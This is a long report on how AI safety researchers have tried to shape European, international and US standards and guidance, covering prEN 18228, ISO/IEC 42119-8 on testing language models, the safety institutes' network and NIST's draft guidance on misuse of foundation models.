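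A draft can fail its vote even after a working group has agreed on it. In October 2025 the same working group agreed unanimously on the draft of prEN 18286, a standard on quality management for the AI Act. ETUC's February 2026 issue reported that the draft then failed its enquiry because too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too little of the population. The enquiry brought 1,288 comments. The editor prepared answers to all of them, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with objections. Portail Qualité listed the standard as published in July.

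This episode makes SaferAI's seats in national delegations look more valuable. An expert who loses an argument in the working group can raise it again in their national delegation, where it may affect the country's vote. Companies can do the same with requirements they consider too demanding.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

Article 9 does not specify who must find the remaining risk acceptable. Under the draft, the provider decides by following a procedure. The scope clause requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable level of risk.

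The table of contents and introduction outline how this would work. The provider's management adopts a policy for setting the criteria, and the provider then sets them for individual risks and for all remaining risks combined. It looks for hazards in the system's intended purpose and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, and tests the system. It then applies precautions in an order of preference, judges the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information once the system is on the market.

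One company that sells software for ranking job applicants could decide that its system may wrongly reject at most 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants, while another could allow 1 in 100. The draft sets no level that would rule out either figure, so an authority would have to examine the companies' reasons. The draft contains general requirements for such criteria, and annexes on the evidence behind them and on fundamental rights. But the annexes are informative, so a company could conform to the standard without following them.

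Rare disasters are a harder case. A provider that believes a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may judge the risk acceptable, and the standard sets no maximum probability for an accident that kills many people. Safety researchers would want to know how the provider made its estimate, since there is no long record of such accidents.

There is little public evidence of what safety participants asked for here. In April 2024 SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, held a workshop in Brussels with more than 50 people, some of them from JTC 21. According to ETUC's account, several civil society organisations wanted quantitative thresholds for acceptable risk, as is common in other industries, and considered civil society well suited to the work. But they wanted the thresholds in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, not in prEN 18228, and ETUC does not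 attribute the demand to SaferAI. A nonprofit could reasonably want quantitative thresholds for models that might cause a catastrophe and still accept procedural requirements for hiring software.

Holtman probably did not expect a number, since he, Pouget and Emborg had written in their 2023 guide that they doubted AI experts would produce one.

The lack of a numerical limit is therefore only weak evidence that safety researchers lost an argument. The standard has to cover everything from medical devices to exam scoring, and one figure could hardly suit them all. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Joint Research Centre recommended a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. Gornet argues that standards bodies stay general to avoid hard choices about values, and would prefer more specific standards for particular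 uses. Both explanations fit the draft, but under either one the committee could still have prescribed who must take part in the judgement. That would have been a smaller gain for safety researchers than a numerical limit.

The Commission may still object. Under its checklist, harmonised standards should have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard that lets each provider set its own criteria is hard to reconcile with that checklist. But the Commission had planned to assess the draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry went ahead, so its officials may have accepted the approach.

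The standard's scope also narrowed late in drafting. In February 2026 ETUC still described the standard as covering possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope clause in the May draft mentions only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The introduction adds damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure, but only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An attack on a power grid would still count, but a gradual loss of human control over important institutions, which worries many safety researchers, would be harder to fit in. The narrower wording is closer to the Act, and ETUC had reported in December that the group was reviewing the scope to clarify whom the standard applied to. No public source links the change to a dispute over catastrophic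 risk.

### The risk catalogue

The 2023 guide had suggested a checklist of hazards, and the standard nearly included one. In spring 2024 Working Group 2 planned an annex, provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", to list sources of AI risk, the harms they could cause, and possible measures against them. The annex drew partly on PLOT4ai, a library of threats designed by Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer in the Netherlands.

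Such a list matters more when a standard leaves the judgement to the provider. A company cannot assess a hazard that nobody there has thought of, and an auditor with a list can ask why the company left a hazard out. But companies may treat the list as complete, and a list of AI hazards goes out of date quickly.

Holtman's style guide explained how to write entries for the catalogue, with advice on the peculiar language of standards. JTC 21's experts could share the guide freely with people outside the committee, who could draft entries together and give them to an expert inside to submit. This complied with the confidentiality rules because no working drafts had to leave the committee. It also let a nonprofit use volunteers who had no seat on any national body. The AI Standards Lab produced its own public catalogue for general-purpose AI in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support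 of Standards*, by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, including Holtman.

The annex did not remain in that form. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the group had set earlier contributions aside to speed up the main standard. ETUC did not name the contributors, so it is unclear how much of this material came from Holtman and his colleagues. The May 2026 draft has a five-page annex, also informative, with examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. The original plan also included measures against them, but the annex's title does not mention these.

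Working Group 2 planned to start a separate risk catalogue project in 2026, using the contributions it had set aside. Portail Qualité's list from July includes a technical report in development called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". The 2024 dashboard mentions an earlier project with almost the same name, which the risk standard had replaced. The old project may have been revived to hold the catalogue, though neither source confirms this. If so, the material will have less legal weight than its contributors might have hoped, because a technical report provides information and cannot become a harmonised standard.

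This result is discouraging for a small group, and fairly ordinary. A committee that is running late can drop an optional contribution even if nobody has rejected it on its merits.

### The timetable and its effects

JTC 21 fell far behind schedule. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for standards, which were due by April 2025. In May 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a slide deck from the Danish standards body, still gave early 2025 as the expected date. The deadline passed without the main standards. Commission representatives told the Copenhagen meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise.

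The table gives the main steps. The last column is a judgement about incentives, since nobody has measured how the steps affected safety researchers.

| Date | Step | Probable effect on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | CEN and CENELEC accept the request | The subjects are settled, and people who join later can argue only about the content |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes | More time to join and persuade, but more months of work to fund |
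| 30 September 2025 | The Technical Board freezes new proposals outside the request | No new European project on frontier models for the time being |
| 14–16 October 2025 | The Technical Board allows publication without a formal vote after a positive enquiry, and asks for small drafting groups | More influence for experts already inside, less for newcomers |
| November 2025 | JTC 21 puts strict time limits on resolving comments | An advantage for whoever has wording ready |
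| 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | Less pressure to drop difficult material, but a longer wait for any legal effect |

The small drafting groups were the most contentious of the October measures. The Technical Board wanted groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the full working groups for information and final comments. Some experts in the working groups objected, and the chair of JTC 21 took their concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. ETUC did not name the six standards. If prEN 18228 was one of them, the change would have favoured Gealy, as a co-project leader, but would not have helped a safety researcher who had joined that autumn and still needed months to learn the procedure.

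The freeze has the most direct consequence for catastrophic risk. Working groups may not begin a project outside the Commission's request until they have resolved the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The request covers high-risk systems, so a proposal for a standard on the most capable general-purpose models would have to wait. The German consultation on prEN 18228 is open until November 2026, so Working Group 2 is unlikely to be free to begin such a project before 2027. The freeze may not have applied to the risk catalogue because the catalogue supports a standard that the Commission requested.

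In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties apply only once standards and other support were available. Under that plan, an expert who delayed a weak standard to improve it could also have delayed the duties. The legislation adopted in 2026 instead set fixed dates of December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A safety researcher can now press for a better text without automatically postponing the duties, but there is still some time pressure. If JTC 21 publishes prEN 18228 in March 2027 as forecast, the Commission will have about eight months to cite it before the first date, and companies will want to read it well before then.

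### What can be traced to safety researchers

Public sources show that Gealy became a co-project leader, Holtman wrote the style guide, and SaferAI staff sat in national delegations, but they do not link any sentence in prEN 18228 to these people. Other groups' contributions are slightly better documented. For example, ETUC reported in 2024 that Equinet, a network of equality bodies, had submitted documents on human oversight and risk management.

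A line in the draft can be hard to trace to whoever proposed it. For example, the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. JTC 21 copied the definition and added a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The note is useful to anyone worried about deliberate misuse, because it makes it harder for a provider to consider only accidents and careless users. A safety researcher might well have proposed it, but so might a consumer group, a cybersecurity expert or a company lawyer who wanted to settle an ambiguity.

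Gealy probably did not introduce the draft's engineering approach, with its hazards, tests and remaining risks, even though it fits his background in testing spacecraft. The working group was already planning to borrow from medical device standards in spring 2024, and the dashboard published that September still named only di Francesco as editor. Gealy may have strengthened the approach or made it more precise.

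His position is still the best evidence that any safety nonprofit has influence in Europe. Someone who drafts answers to hundreds of comments makes many small choices about wording, and colleagues will contest only some of them. We can only infer how far those choices moved the text towards what SaferAI wanted. A project leader also has to write down compromises he dislikes, so the draft is a poor guide to his own views.

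Outsiders cannot count the safety researchers in the committee. When experts use information from outside the official minutes, their code of conduct forbids them to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose *Bias baked in* (2025) criticised the influence of large companies, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of Working Group 2, but the Commission replied that it held neither.

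The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and participant lists. The Ombudsman considered the question unresolved and asked to meet Commission staff by mid-June. The minutes of Working Group 2, if the Commission or the standards bodies release them, may show what SaferAI proposed and which of its proposals were accepted.

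## Safety researchers in the international committees

Gealy, SaferAI's co-project leader on the European risk standard, also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 in the international committee, SC 42, according to AI Standards Hub. The document covers testing AI systems that answer text prompts with text. It would apply directly to a chatbot built on a frontier model, so it is closer to safety researchers' concerns than the European standard is. However, following it would not create a presumption of conformity in Europe.

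SC 42 is a big committee for one person to influence. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 national bodies with a vote, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. Each voting country has one vote, whatever its population, so a researcher who persuades a small delegation gains more here than in CEN. More than 85 liaisons also take part and can propose projects. SC 42 has taken on one proposed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

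### From an idea to a ballot

A project can begin as a preliminary work item, a topic that the committee agrees to explore before it commits to a document. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 registered one on auditing AI management systems. It assigned the topic to a working group, backed a Japanese expert as editor and asked its manager to call for more experts.

The next step is a new proposal setting out the scope, the reasons for the work, an outline and a timetable. National bodies then vote on whether to start the work. In October 2024, when SC 42 asked for a twelve-week ballot on a way of describing machine learning models, it had already endorsed a Chinese expert as editor. A researcher who wants to edit a document should therefore be involved before the vote.

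Some proposals return to an earlier stage. Voting on a broad framework for the evaluation and ethical use of large language models closed on 9 December 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS. Seven weeks later, ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* listed the same title as a preliminary item. ISS gives no reason, but the proposal probably lacked the support to go ahead.

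Singapore's proposal for 42119-8 did better. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* records that voting closed on 10 June 2025, and DIN dates the start of the project to 12 September. The work went to a joint working group on testing, which SC 42 runs with the international committee for software engineering. The group's roadmap in the business plan still used the number 42119-8 for another document, on testing systems that keep learning, which it expected to take up in five years or more, so Singapore's project probably didn't come from the group's own planning. A country with a worked-out proposal can evidently start a project before others that were already planned.

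Once national bodies approve a project, the working group's experts write and revise a working draft. They then send a committee draft to the national bodies for comment. A full international standard normally needs further ballots, while a technical specification (the "TS" in the name) needs only one final vote before publication. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects whose methods are still developing.

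In June 2026, ISO still listed 42119-8 at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. A working group had prepared a draft, according to the project page, but national bodies had not yet received a committee draft.

A similar project, TS 25568 on risks in generative AI, gives a rough estimate of when 42119-8 might be published. SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) set 22 January 2025 as the closing date for votes on TS 25568, which had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, some 17 months later. At the same speed, 42119-8 would reach that stage around November 2026. Another SC 42 proposal form allowed a year from committee draft to publication, which would put 42119-8 at the end of 2027. That would be two and a half years after the vote, a long time for a document about testing language models.

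### What 42119-8 would ask of a tester

Singapore argued for the project by saying that people test generative AI inconsistently, so their results are hard to compare, and that companies, including model developers, increasingly want a common method. This argument appears in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, on the website of BSI, the British standards body. SmartCitiesWorld traces the project to Singapore's domestic work, which includes a testing toolkit called AI Verify and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

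The specification would cover two main methods. In benchmarking, the tester gives the system a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers against criteria chosen beforehand. In red teaming, people or other models probe for bad behaviour and adjust their approach based on what works. A benchmark is easier to repeat, but a red team may find problems that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

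The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (using a model to reconstruct information about that data). Singapore deliberately separated red teaming from wider security testing, so SmartCitiesWorld's description of it as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks is misleading here.

How much of this concerns catastrophic risk will depend on the drafting. The proposal's examples of risk are false answers, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also mentions "potential for misuse", which would allow an editor to include tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The restriction to text is harder to overcome. An AI agent that operates a computer over several hours can do harm that no single answer would reveal, and a specification for text-to-text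 systems may not cover such an agent. AI Standards Hub describes Gealy's project as addressing "advanced" language models, but that word is not in the official title or scope.

The scope mentions safety in brackets, saying that the document covers "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)". The proposal repeats this phrase in explaining why the work is needed. Singapore's starter kit, by contrast, has safety in its name. The most likely explanation is that counting safety as part of quality let the project fit with SC 42's existing standards on the quality of AI systems and those it was writing on evaluating language processing. The proposal refers to both. No published account identifies who suggested the wording.

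The formula makes safety testing part of the job without defining it, so a tester could measure only accuracy and offensive language and call the result a quality assessment. To prevent this, the working group would need to write a clause requiring testers to look for dangerous capabilities, or at least to justify not doing so. An editor from a safety nonprofit might be expected to draft such a clause, but the other experts would still have to accept it.

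Singapore proposed a qualitative specification that sets out what an assessment should cover, without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. A company that attacked its model with only 50 prompts would not be in breach for that reason alone, even if another company used 50,000. The European risk standard similarly lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. A fixed number of prompts would be a crude measure, since 50 good attacks can reveal more than thousands of poor ones. But without any figure, an auditor has to judge whether the tester tried hard enough.

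MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is also contributing to 42119-8. It took part in SC 42's Sydney meeting, which was held on 20–24 October 2025 (Standards Australia, 2025). MLCommons wants the document to explain what makes a benchmark useful and how to keep it relevant as AI improves. It has practical experience from running AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and tests of computing speed. It also has an interest in the outcome, because a standard that describes good benchmarks may lead companies to use MLCommons's benchmarks.

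MLCommons has a second project in SC 42, ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to implement the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001. There it argues for benchmarking throughout a system's life, not only before release. It also reports that two other documents in the testing series, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. This is unusually clear evidence of an outside organisation's work reaching an SC 42 text, though being cited as an example does not make a benchmark mandatory. MLCommons said both documents had reached the publication stage, but ISO's June 2026 list shows 42119-2 as published and 42119-3 as still awaiting final approval.

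SC 42 has a separate red teaming project, TS 42119-7. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, it applies to all types of AI system and covers how to identify risks, plan an exercise and report the findings. It could therefore help somebody test an agent or an image generator, which 42119-8 would not obviously do. But its scope includes only guidance, which a company cannot fail to meet, while 42119-8 is to contain requirements as well. SC 42 registered 42119-7 in April 2025, and it too was at stage 20.00 in June 2026. Because 42119-8 is supposed to build on 42119-7, Gealy's group has to either write about red teaming before the general text is settled or wait for it.

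### A preliminary item on safety

Gealy is also leading a more ambitious project, a new preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen described him as its editor in May 2026. The document would treat safety as its own subject rather than as a part of quality. Its title lists models separately from the systems built on them, so it could cover a frontier model before anyone has turned it into a product.

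Little else about it is public. Z/Yen's description gives no scope and lists no supporting country or company. ISO's public project list omits the item, but it also omits the language model framework that ISS had listed as preliminary in January, so the omission doesn't show whether the item has progressed. A preliminary item doesn't commit SC 42 to producing a document. Gealy and his colleagues would have to turn it into a proposal and win a ballot to get one. What happened to the language model framework suggests that a broad title makes this harder, although 42119-8 shows that countries will vote for a narrower project.

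A 2025 comparison of company safety frameworks with international standards gives a better idea of what Gealy might want. He wrote it with Holtman, SaferAI's Siméon Campos and many others, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it. They found that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and are updated too slowly. They recommended combining the standards' systematic approach with the companies' more specific measures. A document on model safety would be an obvious place to try this, but no published scope confirms this plan.

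SC 42's working groups mention artificial general intelligence only once in their own roadmaps, as a "potential AGI related topic" that the group on computational methods puts five or more years away. The new item suggests that at least some members are willing to discuss safety sooner.

Safety researchers in the international committees may face competition from an American text. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join a US project on the unique risks of frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS, an American standards developer, runs the project with support from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. The United States could later propose the result to SC 42. If the American text is ready first, safety researchers may end up commenting on a framework that developers helped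 to write. They can reduce that risk by joining the US project, which is open to academics and civil society. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, one of the groups behind the early submission to NIST, was due to speak on the subject at an ANSI conference in July.

### Government institutes as a second way in

A nonprofit has to find money and a seat for each expert. Government AI safety institutes have public funding, and some of them test frontier models themselves. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Kristina Fort considered how the institutes might use these advantages. She judged three possible groups by how quickly they could write and revise standards, how widely others would accept the results, and how much technical knowledge they had.

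| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

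The first group would work quickly because it has few members and they broadly agree, but China and others might reject standards they did not help write. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff. A US–Chinese effort could build trust between the two leading AI powers and set a minimum level of safety for both. The effort would need strong political backing, and most other countries and civil society would have little say.

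SC 42 was the easiest option to arrange, since it already existed. The institutes would have the smallest role there, because ISO accepts only one member per country. An institute could advise its national body or have a staff member nominated to a working group. Fort hoped this would also reduce the influence of industry, which national bodies otherwise rely on for technical advice.

The scores are Fort's judgements, and SC 42's low mark for expertise seems the most doubtful. She based it on the national bodies, which are general standards organisations. But those bodies appoint experts to write the documents, and the experts can include people such as Gealy. The low mark for speed looks fair, given how long 42119-8 is taking.

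Fort also considered IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. She thought IEEE less suitable for international work because its participants are disproportionately American. The ITU was more political and had lost some large US companies. She thought a standard could go through more than one group, since IEEE could write it quickly and then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval.

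Something close to Fort's first group now exists. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the US government launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, describes its recent work. The network's members include Kenya and all the Seoul signatories on Fort's list except Germany and Italy, but not China. The members have replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and the American institute had already changed its name to CAISI.

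The network completed its first best practice document around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document, which builds on NIST guidance, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting a model's full capabilities, and keeping records. The institutes took roughly twenty months from the launch to produce it, which is slower than Fort's "high" might suggest, but SC 42 takes about that long just to get from a vote to a committee draft.

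Some members have also published on issues that a testing standard will have to address. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole system and not only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the test. This exception creates a problem for 42119-8, which is meant to make results reproducible. An evaluator who tests for knowledge of biological weapons has good reason to keep the questions secret, so the specification would need another way for a second evaluator to check the result.

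The institutes' influence on SC 42 is clearest in Singapore's proposal. It cites the network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, and a red teaming guide by Japan's institute, to show that evaluators already combine several methods. It also names Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Within months of the tests, a national body had thus used the institutes' work to help justify an international project. SmartCitiesWorld credits the proposal to Singapore and mentions the country's safety institute, but does not describe any role for the institute in drafting it.

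The best practice document has no comparable link to a standards body. AISI mentions continued coordination with such bodies but reports no submission to one. The standards organisations have not given the institutes a formal role either. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four joint commitments by ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, on matters such as human rights and wider participation, and none mentions the institutes.

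The network plans to work on agents next, which 42119-8 may not cover, but its existing advice on benchmarks fits that draft well. Britain, Japan and Singapore all have national bodies in SC 42, and any of them could submit that advice as comments.

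## The US safety consortium and NIST guidance

In the United States, safety researchers could reach the people drafting official guidance without going through a standards committee. In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, launched a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. That July the institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models. Researchers could advise as consortium members, comment publicly on the drafts, or both. But the institute was part of the government, and a new administration took office in January 2025, before the guidance was final.

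### Joining by contract

To join a NIST consortium, an organisation sends a letter of interest describing the expertise, products, data or models it can offer. If NIST approves the applicant, the two sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal agency do research with outsiders. VentureBeat reported an annual fee of $1,000 at the launch. Members work in groups organised by subject. They can offer evidence, methods and advice, but they cannot vote, and NIST alone decides what to publish.

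Unlike in JTC 21 or SC 42, a company that dislikes a recommendation cannot block it through a national vote, so a researcher with a good argument only has to convince NIST. But a member who fails to convince NIST has no national body to turn to. NIST also answers to whoever is in government, and it tells applicants that the consortium's activities may change with current government priorities.

Individuals cannot join the consortium, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026. A member organisation's agreement must name everyone who contributes, including temporary helpers who never deal with NIST. A member would therefore have to add outside volunteers, like those who could help with the European risk catalogue, to its agreement before they could contribute. Foreign organisations can join, and several of the safety nonprofits in the consortium are European.

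Outsiders know little about what the members have done. NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent". But it has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST now gives the complete list of activities only to members. Public comments on draft guidance are much better evidence of influence, because anyone can compare them with the next draft.

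### The founding members

NIST invited applications to the consortium in November 2023 and received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January. It launched the consortium with more than 200 members, and membership eventually passed 280.

The founding list, which NIST (2024) published in February, includes seven nonprofits that work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI:

- the Center for AI Safety
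- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in Oxford
- SaferAI, which also works on the European risk standard
- FAR AI
- Redwood Research
- METR, which tests what frontier models can do
- Apollo Research, which tests whether they deceive people

SecureBio, which works on biological threats, joined too. So did research organisations with broader interests, such as RAND and Georgetown's CSET. The academic members included three Stanford centres, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins.

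The seven nonprofits made up about 3% of the membership. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were members, as were several large banks, the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. Such a mixed group would have had trouble agreeing on a standard, but the consortium's role was only advisory.

The planned work suited safety researchers quite well. VentureBeat's list of nine subjects includes how to identify capabilities that could cause harm, conduct red teaming, and manage the safety of the most capable general models. It also includes digital content authentication and workforce skills. In *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), the chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists said it was proud to help shape frameworks for AI safety.

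The institute's funding was in doubt from the start. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of AI ethics at Twitter, told VentureBeat that the White House had given the institute an unfunded mandate. A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million to set it up, but it was unclear whether Congress would agree.

### The generative AI profile

NIST published the two documents that mattered most to safety researchers on 26 July 2024. One was the final version of its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, as Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports. The other was the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, on managing the risk that someone will misuse a powerful model. The generative AI profile accompanies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, on which a group at Berkeley had also made submissions.

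The profile and AI 800-1 are both voluntary. The profile covers generative AI in general, while the institute limited AI 800-1 to deliberate misuse and referred readers to the profile and other guidance for problems such as bias and false answers. GovAI had commented on a draft of the profile earlier in 2024, but its influence is easier to trace in AI 800-1 because its researchers proposed replacement sentences for particular passages.

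### A public comment and the next draft

The first draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before training a model to reporting incidents after release. Under each objective, the institute suggested practices, along with documents that could show whether a developer had followed them. The guidance applies to what the institute calls dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health.

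Five GovAI researchers replied in their own names in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues). Jonas Schuett belonged to one of the consortium's working groups, so he could also give advice within it. Markus Anderljung, another of the five, had helped write the 2022 forum post on how safety practices could pass through standards into law.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The table compares the two drafts on seven of the researchers' requests.

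| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Request by Schuett and colleagues | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is too much | Set a risk threshold for each way of misusing the model | Use thresholds for capabilities as well, and base release decisions mainly on those | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, with no threshold |
| Physical security | Plan security practices against theft of the model | Name physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Plan for "information security and physical security" |
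| Companies that supply computing power | Mentioned as possible partners in deployment | Recognise their role, including checks on customers who train large models | New passage on protecting models from theft, but no customer checks |
| The most capable models | No separate tier | Stricter practices above 10^26 training operations | Practices may vary with the developer's size and resources |
| Safety cases | Some of the elements | A complete written case, reviewed before release | Some of the elements |
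| AI agents | No specific monitoring advice | Monitor what agents do to their surroundings, and let agents identify themselves | No specific monitoring advice |
| Near misses | Not mentioned | Include them in incident reports | Not mentioned |

The most interesting change was to the thresholds. Under the first draft, a developer would define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat, such as a small group using the model to make a biological weapon, then estimate the actual risk and compare the two. Schuett and colleagues objected that estimates of the probability and severity of such harm were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred that developers set capability thresholds in advance, test the model against them, and release a model that reached one only with adequate safeguards. Several frontier developers already worked this way.

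The institute moved closer to the GovAI researchers' approach in its second draft, which asked developers to list the capabilities that might lead to misuse, identify the safeguards each one required, and give evidence that these were adequate. But it dropped the recommendation to set thresholds in advance, so a developer following the draft can wait for the test results before deciding what level of capability is high enough to matter. Thresholds are useful partly because companies find them harder to change after publishing them, so safety researchers may have lost as much as they gained.

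Physical security is the clearest match. The GovAI researchers asked the institute to mention it in one recommendation about planning, and the institute did. They had pointed out that a G7 code of conduct already included it, which made the request easy to grant.

The institute did not adopt the proposal on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers of the most capable models to write one before each release, have it reviewed internally, and publish as much as they safely could. Under the second draft, developers are to record their basis for deciding that the risk was under control, but they could do that in a paragraph, without a connected argument that a reviewer could check for gaps.

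The researchers also made an error in one of their suggested sentences. They described the most capable models as those trained with less than 10^26 operations, but the rest of their comment makes clear that they meant more than 10^26. If the institute had copied the sentence, the heaviest expectations would have fallen on the smaller models.

### Who deserves the credit

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, so a change that matches one commenter's request may not have been made because of it. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. The AI Alliance, an association founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, reported that NIST had also adopted many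 of its recommendations.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, may have influenced the structure of AI 800-1. Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* called for objectives that followed a model's life cycle, from before training to the analysis of incidents. The AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives in much the same order but added a diagram showing where each belongs in the life cycle. The change is modest, and other commenters may also have suggested it.

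The institute's list of main changes begins with more detail on testing, including a new appendix on methods, and two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. These additions are useful to anyone trying to measure catastrophic risk. For example, the institute suggested testing whether novices can complete difficult steps of a laboratory procedure with a model's help, or substituting a harmless substance with similar properties for a dangerous one.

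The institute also gave more weight to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting information that is already public as a risk of the model. But if each new model helps an attacker only slightly more than the last, a developer could call every increase small while the total danger grows. Safety researchers would want developers to also compare new models with a fixed earlier baseline, which the institute did not recommend.

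The largest omission from AI 800-1 is accidental harm. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that the draft was about misuse but called for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. The US AI Safety Institute stated in a footnote to the second draft that it did not cover accidental harm to public safety. Even if NIST had accepted every change that safety groups wanted, the guidance would have left out the danger that concerns many of them most.

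### An unfinished draft

The institute published the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump became president. Trump then revoked the executive order that had directed NIST to write such guidance. The comment period stayed open until 15 March, and safety groups continued to submit comments. The Center for AI Policy published its response on 19 March.

AI 800-1 seems never to have gone beyond this second draft. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that described it as still a draft and an active initiative as of August 2025. The generative AI profile, by contrast, had been final for six months when the government changed. Both drafts of AI 800-1 remain available for developers to follow voluntarily, but auditors and buyers have less reason to insist on an unfinished document.

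GovAI's researchers and the other commenters had just over six weeks to respond to the first draft, and the institute then took about four months to revise it. This was much faster than work on the European risk standard, but the institute still needed one more round, and the next administration had other priorities.

### Two changes of mission

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop described this as a turn away from safety, but CAISI still evaluates models, and MeriTalk calls it the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier AI. The consortium attracted little public attention for almost another year.

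On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the US safety consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its tasks now include promoting the use of American AI technology.

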